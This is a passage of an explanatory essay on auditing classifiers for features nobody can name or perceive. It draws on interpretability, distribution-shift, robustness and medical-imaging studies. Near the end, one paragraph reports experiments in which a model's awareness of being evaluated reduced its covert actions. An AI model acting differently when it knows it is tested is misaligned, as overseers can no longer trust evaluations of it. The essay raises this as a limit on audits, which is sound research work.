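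The rejected names failed for different reasons. The reviewers found the name "Politics" on a dimension that mostly responded to sports and injuries. "Cake Day Celebration" was too narrow, because the dimension also responded to "wish", "heart" and "home". "Oil" fitted some of the phrases, but the examples also included welfare protests, power shortages and an airport collapse.

A better name would fix some of the remaining 35% of cases, and others may be compounds or unrelated cues sharing a dimension, so the 35% is not a count of inexpressible features. The accepted names are uncertain too, because the reviewers compared them with selected evidence without using them to predict new cases. Ranjbar and colleagues accept that some dimensions may have no clean human name.

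### Asking a reviewer what is different

In the third type of audit, the auditor gives a reviewer (a person or a language model) two sets of examples, such as the apples a classifier passed and those it marked down, and asks how they differ. The auditor doesn't need a list at the start because the concepts come from the reviewer's vocabulary.

An automated system called VisDiff splits the work into two steps, and *RadDiff* adapts it to medical scans. A "proposer" takes about 20 images from each set, describes them in words and suggests possible differences. A "ranker" then checks each suggestion c against all the images:

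score(c) = average match with c in set A − average match with c in set B

The system can miss a difference because the proposer never suggests it or because the ranker puts something else first. *RadDiff* measured both on 57 pairs of X-ray sets with known differences, giving half credit for partly correct descriptions. Its system put the right difference first 47% of the time, and 23% on the hardest pairs. The right difference was somewhere on its list in about 90% of cases, so ranking caused most of the misses.

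On X-rays, the original VisDiff put the right difference first in fewer than 2% of cases and listed it at all in 29%. It does much better on everyday photographs, where *ImageSet2Text* (2025) reports that the right difference was among its first five suggestions for 99% of easy pairs. *RadDiff* replaced VisDiff's two main components with models trained on medical images, and the first-place score on X-rays rose to 29%. An auditor therefore can't assume that a tool that does well on ordinary pictures will do well on specialised ones.

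Rare differences are also easy to miss. Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, give the example of a new fashion for pink cars. Their test has 320 pairs of sets of road images, and researchers can dilute a difference until it applies to only a few images. If 1% of the cars in one set are pink and none are in the other, a sample of 20 has an 18% chance of including a pink car and less than a 2% chance of including at least two. The ranker checks every image, but only for differences that the proposer has suggested from the sample.

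Systems for text work similarly. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes one that compares pairs of documents, then summarises or groups the differences into a limited number of hypotheses. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that a method of this kind described differences between language models about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders, and usually in more abstract terms. The field had no established measures of quality, so they had to propose their own.

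Reviewers of this kind miss imperceptible features because a description of a picture leaves out whatever the describer cannot detect. Readable data can have the same problem, as the filtered number lists did. An unnamed feature might produce only a vague suggestion, such as "the skin looks tired", which the ranker cannot match reliably.

For a compound feature, the proposer has to generate the whole combination, and the separate parts of an exclusive-or rule would each score zero. For an inexpressible feature, the proposer has no usable sentence to generate, but it will still output something, as a text decoder does. The ranker may then give a high score to a familiar concept that correlates with the feature.

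The known differences in these tests all began as written descriptions. For the X-rays, a language model suggested 150 differences and radiologists kept 57. Truetsch and colleagues wrote their list by hand. The tests therefore measure how often a reviewer misses something that people can already name. To measure the other kinds of miss, researchers could add a faint ripple to one of two matched sets of photographs and record how often the reviewer mentions it and what the reviewer suggests instead.

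## What can an audit establish about a feature nobody can describe?

Auditors can experiment on a feature once they can pick it out, as the packing plant's auditors did with the direction in the middle layer, even if every interpretation of it fails. If they can't pick it out, they can still test whether the model as a whole relies on something it shouldn't. In both cases they need to be able to describe the outcome they measure, but not the feature that causes it.

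### Changing a feature without naming it

Pierucci and colleagues sketch a procedure for designated features. The auditor starts with a structure that recurs in the model's internal states, pushes the state along that structure or removes it, and records a measurable consequence. The consequence doesn't have to make sense to people. One of their examples is a higher probability that the first and fifteenth words of a reply both contain the letter "a".

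Any large change to an internal state can disturb the output, so the auditor repeats the experiment with changes of the same size in random directions. Suppose removing the candidate changes whether the model refuses a request on 8% of prompts, and the largest effect among 99 random directions is 3%. If the candidate were no different from the random directions, it would have a 1% chance of ranking first. This test is fairly easy to pass, because a random direction may have little to do with anything the model computes. A stricter test would compare the candidate with directions along which the state normally varies just as much.

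The auditor also has to decide what "removing" a feature means. Suppose the reading is about 18 on inputs without the feature and 25 on inputs with it. Setting the reading to zero would create a state the model never normally reaches, so Pierucci and colleagues require a justified reference value, which here could be 18.

Finally, the auditor repeats the experiment on fresh data, with the procedure fixed in advance. Pierucci and colleagues suggest summarising the evidence as a ratio:

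Bayes factor = P(results | the feature has a specific effect) / P(results | any disturbance would do this)

A factor of 20 means the results are 20 times as probable if the feature has an effect of its own as they are if it has none. It does not measure how large the effect is.

This is a research programme, not a result, and the paper does not report an inexpressible feature that passed these tests.

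### Entries that track a feature but do nothing

Interventions are necessary because an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary can follow a feature closely without affecting the model's answer. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on artificial languages with known grammars. One language consists of arithmetic expressions that put the operation first, as in "plus 3 4", so the model has to track how many parts are still missing.

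An autoencoder found an entry that was active exactly when one part was missing. If the model used this entry to decide when to stop, forcing it to its highest value should have made the model stop after one more part. But in four examples that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more parts, the model wrote the right number whether the entry was set to its highest value, to zero, or to its highest value with the sign reversed. Changing an entry for adjectives in a simplified version of English also had no visible effect.

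The models must have kept some kind of count because they finished the expressions correctly. Other entries may have carried the same information. An auditor who saw only the correlation would have identified this entry as the counter and might have expected to control the model by changing it.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, found a similar gap in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Their simplest illustration has two numbers that are always equal and an output that depends only on the second. The first number predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone doesn't affect the output. In the language models, they removed single entries and compared the effects with two kinds of prediction. Predictions based on how an entry varied with the output got the direction of the effect right in 17% to 35% of cases, counting predictions of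 no change as wrong. Predictions based on the model's calculated sensitivity to small changes were right in 91% to 97%.

An auditor can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss an entry that seems inactive but may still be useful for changing the model. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, studied a small network whose 22 features were known exactly. Every feature had a dictionary entry that pointed in almost the right direction, but in a well-trained autoencoder two of these entries never became active when their feature was present, and in a poorly trained one 17 never did. Some pairs of features pointed in opposite directions. An entry's activation cannot be negative, so an entry aligned with one feature in the pair was inactive for the other. Removing the inactive entry did nothing, but pushing the state along its direction, with the right sign, strongly changed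 the matching output. An auditor should therefore test additions as well as removals.

Interventions on dictionary entries have side effects too. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) examines autoencoders that keep only the highest-scoring entries, and reports that reducing one entry by a tenth changed the set of active entries in 19% to 25% of interventions. The auditor may then attribute to one entry an effect that other entries partly caused.

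A feature may have a clear effect and still be hard to describe. According to *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), a feature can help determine which earlier words a model uses without matching any recognisable word in the input or output. An auditor can measure this effect precisely and still not know what those earlier words have in common.

### Testing on data from somewhere else

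An auditor can test the model on data from a new source without specifying any feature. If the model relies on something that predicts the answer only in data from the original source, its accuracy should fall.

Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, trained a network to detect tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.999 on other X-rays from the same dataset, but only 0.629 on each of two outside collections, Montgomery and Shenzhen. The outside X-rays contained enough information to do better, since two ready-made medical models reached 0.976 on Montgomery and 0.950 on Shenzhen. The network had therefore learned something that did not carry over, but the test does not show whether this was a property of the scanners, the patients or how each collection was assembled.

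Changing the comparison group can expose a different problem. MedSigLIP, one of the ready-made models, had an AUC of 0.953 when it compared tuberculosis patients with healthy people. When Akhtar and colleagues kept the same tuberculosis images but replaced the healthy people with patients who had other illnesses, the AUC fell to 0.647. In another collection, the model's AUC for distinguishing tuberculosis from pneumonia was 0.331, so the pneumonia patient received the higher tuberculosis score in about two thirds of pairs. The model may be responding partly to illness in general.

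What an audit finds also depends on the measure it uses. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested a network developed on one hospital's X-rays. At a new hospital, its average AUC across eight findings fell only from 0.857 to 0.824, but the share of patients with edema (fluid build-up) whom it correctly flagged fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score drops by the same amount, the order stays the same but hardly anyone passes the old cut-off.

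A more controlled version of the test changes the source and keeps the subject fixed. The packing plant could photograph each apple with both cameras. Any systematic difference in the verdicts would then come from the photography, and the auditors would find the problem without knowing about the ripple. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends the same approach for medicine, with researchers scanning the same specimen more than once.

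These tests can expose a feature of any of the four kinds, but only if its relation to the right answer changes between sources. A test at a second plant would miss the imperceptible ripple if the camera there had the same fault and photographed the same sort of fruit. The unnamed look of the skin might work at both plants because it really does indicate bruising. If the compound of stalk, sticker and shadow occurs on one apple in 200, a test with 1,000 apples contains only about five examples, too few to affect the average noticeably. An inexpressible feature can cause a clear drop in accuracy without helping anyone describe it.

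### Removing part of the input

An auditor can rule out a class of signals at once by degrading the input. Blurring, for example, removes the ripple and other fine detail but keeps broader patterns. If the classifier's accuracy then fell sharply, the auditor would suspect that it had relied on fine detail.

But accuracy can also fall because the classifier has never seen blurred pictures. To separate the two explanations, the auditor can train a new classifier on blurred pictures. If it matches the original's accuracy on sharp ones, the blurred pictures contain enough information for the task. That doesn't prove the original used this information, so the auditor needs both results.

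In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) applied eleven kinds of realistic image change to twelve pathology models, which analyse pictures of tissue. They strengthened each change step by step and measured the effect on accuracy. The pathology models withstood the changes better than older image networks, and medium-sized models did at least as well as larger ones. Such tests measure how well a model handles poor images. Finding out what it relies on requires changes that remove one kind of signal and leave the rest alone, as in the filtered chest X-rays.

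Removal can detect compound features that correlation misses. Under the exclusive-or rule about the stalk and the sticker, neither part correlated with the verdict. But if the auditor covers the sticker area so that every apple seems to lack a sticker, the verdict changes on every apple that had one, which is half of them. The auditor learns that something in that area matters without having to guess the rule.

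The method can miss a signal when another signal carries the same information. If the classifier can detect the faulty camera from either the ripple or a slight tint, removing only one of them may not change its accuracy. An unnamed feature is easy to remove if it is in a known place, such as the skin near the stalk. An inexpressible one may be spread over every region and every level of detail, in which case no filter will isolate it. The auditor would have to remove it from the internal state instead, which requires a designation.

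### Proving that small changes cannot matter

All these tests try only a sample of the possible changes. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change below a given size can alter the model's answer for a particular input.

The pooling classifier from the earlier example adds up 50,000 pixels. A typical image's total is 500 units from the cut-off, where one unit is the standard deviation of a single pixel. If every pixel changes by less than 0.01 units, the total changes by less than 500, so the classifier's answer cannot change. This certificate is valid but covers only changes of less than half a brightness level per pixel.

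Large neural networks are too complicated for such a simple calculation. One solution, called randomised smoothing, is to make many noisy copies of the picture, classify each copy and take the most common answer. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the share of all possible noisy copies that give this answer. If p is above one half, the answer cannot change as long as the alteration is shorter than

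r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ reverses the bell-curve function Φ, and length is measured as for adversarial perturbations. The guarantee works because a small alteration to the picture only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so most of the old and new clouds overlap.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified length is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. That covers the attacks of length 0.5 that reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to zero. Even after the worst such attack, at least 63% of the noisy copies would still give the same answer. The auditor estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee comes with a confidence level. If all 1,000 sampled copies agree, for example, the auditor can be 99.9% confident that p is above 0.993. Noise of this strength also lowers accuracy, because it typically changes each pixel by dozens of brightness levels and can hide real detail.

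A certificate covers changes up to a certain size, and a change can exceed that size even if people cannot see it. The ripple spans up to one two-hundredth of the brightness range, so removing it changes each number in the picture by up to 0.0025. A colour picture 224 pixels square has about 150,000 numbers, so the total length of the change could reach 0.97. Nobody would notice the difference, but it is outside the certified 0.58, so the ripple could still determine the verdict.

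For the other three kinds, too, the guarantee depends on how much the input must change to switch the feature on or off. Covering a sticker or changing the look of the skin usually changes the input a lot, so a certified classifier may still rely on either. It may also rely on an inexpressible feature that only large changes affect. Nor does a certificate establish that the answer is right, since a classifier that called every apple bruised would be perfectly robust.

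### Training against an unidentified shortcut

If an auditor knows where each example came from, developers can train the model to rely less on that source without finding out which features reveal it. Pathology models often need this. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten of them and found that most grouped images by medical centre more clearly than by biological class. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that researchers could predict the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy for nine of the ten models.

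In adversarial adaptation, a second network is trained to identify the hospital from the model's internal state, and the model is trained to identify the disease while making the second network fail. Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, found that this reduced the hospital signal and largely preserved accuracy on disease. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* cites a case in which the AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579. Chance is 0.5, so some signal remained, and a different classifier might recover more of it.

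In *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology*, Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026) instead reduced the statistical difference between a model's internal states for images from different hospitals. This improved results at the target hospital, whether they used unlabelled images from it or none.

When developers don't know the source of each example, they can train one classifier, find its mistakes and give those examples more weight when training the next. Suppose the ripple agrees with bruising on 900 of 1,000 apples. A classifier that relies on the ripple gets the other 100 wrong. If developers count each of those 100 apples nine times when training the next classifier, the ripple agrees and disagrees with bruising equally often, so it no longer helps predict bruising. The method fails if the ripple agrees with bruising on every apple, because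 a classifier that relies on it then makes no mistakes. The method also gives extra weight to mislabeled apples.

None of these methods guarantees that the shortcut is gone. An auditor can check by comparing the model's internal states for similar cases from different sources. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, measured whether models placed an image closer to one with the same biology from another source or to one with different biology from the same source. Across 20 models, those that grouped images more by biology tended to lose less accuracy to shortcuts.

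Training can also remove useful information. If one hospital treats more cases of advanced cancer than the others, signs of advanced cancer help to identify the hospital, and the model may learn to ignore them. Developers need labels only for the source, not for the feature, which is an advantage when the feature is imperceptible, unnamed or inexpressible. A compound feature is harder to remove if each of its parts is useful on its own, because the training would have to change how the model combines them. Training the model to ignore the source also leaves in place any harmful feature that is equally common at every source.

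### Records of where the data came from

All the comparisons between sources assume that the auditor knows which data the model has already seen. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) shows how much this can matter. The researchers screened public brain scans for duplicates and found that accuracy was about four percentage points lower on a clean part of the test set. Without the screening, scores on outside data would mostly have reflected images the models had effectively seen. On the filtered outside data, models that had seemed equally good performed differently, and the one with the best validation accuracy did worst.

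Duplicate screening is a poor substitute for records. Akhtar and colleagues' software flagged 313 evaluation images that resembled images in other collections, but the researchers could not confirm which were copies. They removed all 313 and retrained their tuberculosis network. On the remaining X-rays, its AUC rose from 0.633 to 0.733 for Shenzhen and from 0.627 to 0.678 for Montgomery. On each collection, however, two of the five training runs got worse, so the researchers could not attribute the gain to removing copies.

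Akhtar and colleagues had a similar problem with the ready-made models. The developers of one had listed a test collection among its training sources, so its results on that collection were not an independent test. The others had no such record, but they may still have been trained on the images. The comparison of these models with Akhtar and colleagues' own network is therefore less certain than it would be with complete records.

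Records can also provide labels that a person cannot supply by looking, such as which camera took a photograph. If records showed that one model wrote another's training data, an auditor would have reason to suspect subliminal learning even when the text looks harmless. Records can help the auditor find the examples in which an unnamed or compound feature arose. They may also help locate the origin of an inexpressible feature without making its meaning any clearer.

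But a complete record of the data doesn't show what the model learned from it. Even if auditors knew the camera, orchard and date of every apple photograph, the classifier could still combine the stalk, the sticker and the shadow in a way nobody expected.

### Judging a feature by its effects

The main objection is that an auditor who doesn't know what a feature means cannot tell whether it is harmful or predict when it will matter. Pierucci and colleagues reply that people can measure and control some things before understanding them. This reply is convincing for harms the auditor can observe.

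Suppose the packing plant's auditors remove the unexplained direction while the classifier sorts 10,000 apples, and 200 verdicts change. They cut these apples open and find that 150 verdicts went from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right, so the feature prevents 150 mistakes and causes 50. If 40 of those 50 apples came from one grower, the auditors have also found a group that the feature disadvantages. They can learn all this without knowing what the direction represents, as long as they know what counts as a wrong verdict and who grew each apple.

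They do need to think of comparing growers. An audit by effects therefore still depends on people listing possible harms, though not features. This is an improvement, because many different features can cause the same harm. It doesn't help with a harm that nobody thought to measure.

The measurements also apply mainly to cases like the ones tested. If the auditors see no harmful verdicts in 3,000 randomly chosen cases, they can be about 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. That still allows up to 1,000 harmful verdicts in a million cases. If the plant starts packing a new variety of apple, the calculation no longer supports that limit.

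Guo and colleagues prove a more general version of this problem. Observations of a model's internal states and outputs cannot determine what would happen if the state moved in a direction that never varied in the observations. Suppose the first neuron in a two-neuron layer has the value 3 on every test photograph. Then the rules

output = second neuron

and

output = second neuron + 100 × (first neuron − 3)

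give identical results throughout the test. On a new photograph where the first neuron is 4, they differ by 100.

An auditor with access to the model's weights can calculate how the model responds to a small change in the first neuron, and would see the difference at once. The effects of larger changes are less predictable. When Guo and colleagues raised entries to five times their highest observed activity, the effect per unit of increase differed from the small-change prediction by more than half in most cases. The auditor can run the model at any state they choose, but they still have to decide which states and inputs to try.

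Some models may also behave differently because someone is testing them. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Schoen and colleagues in which a model's explicit reasoning about being evaluated could reduce its covert actions, and removing that reasoning could increase them. A measurement of an effect may therefore be accurate for the test but misleading about ordinary use.

Knowing what a feature means helps an auditor think of situations that haven't been tested. An auditor who knows that a classifier relies on a sticker being missing can predict trouble if the plant stops using stickers, but one who knows only the feature's number has no reason to test that change in advance.

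They can still watch the feature while the classifier is in use. If its reading stayed between −2 and 7 throughout the audit, the plant could have a person check any apple with a reading of 12. This would catch some unfamiliar cases without anyone having to explain the feature. It would miss a new variety of apple whose reading of 5, well inside the tested range, led to the wrong verdict.
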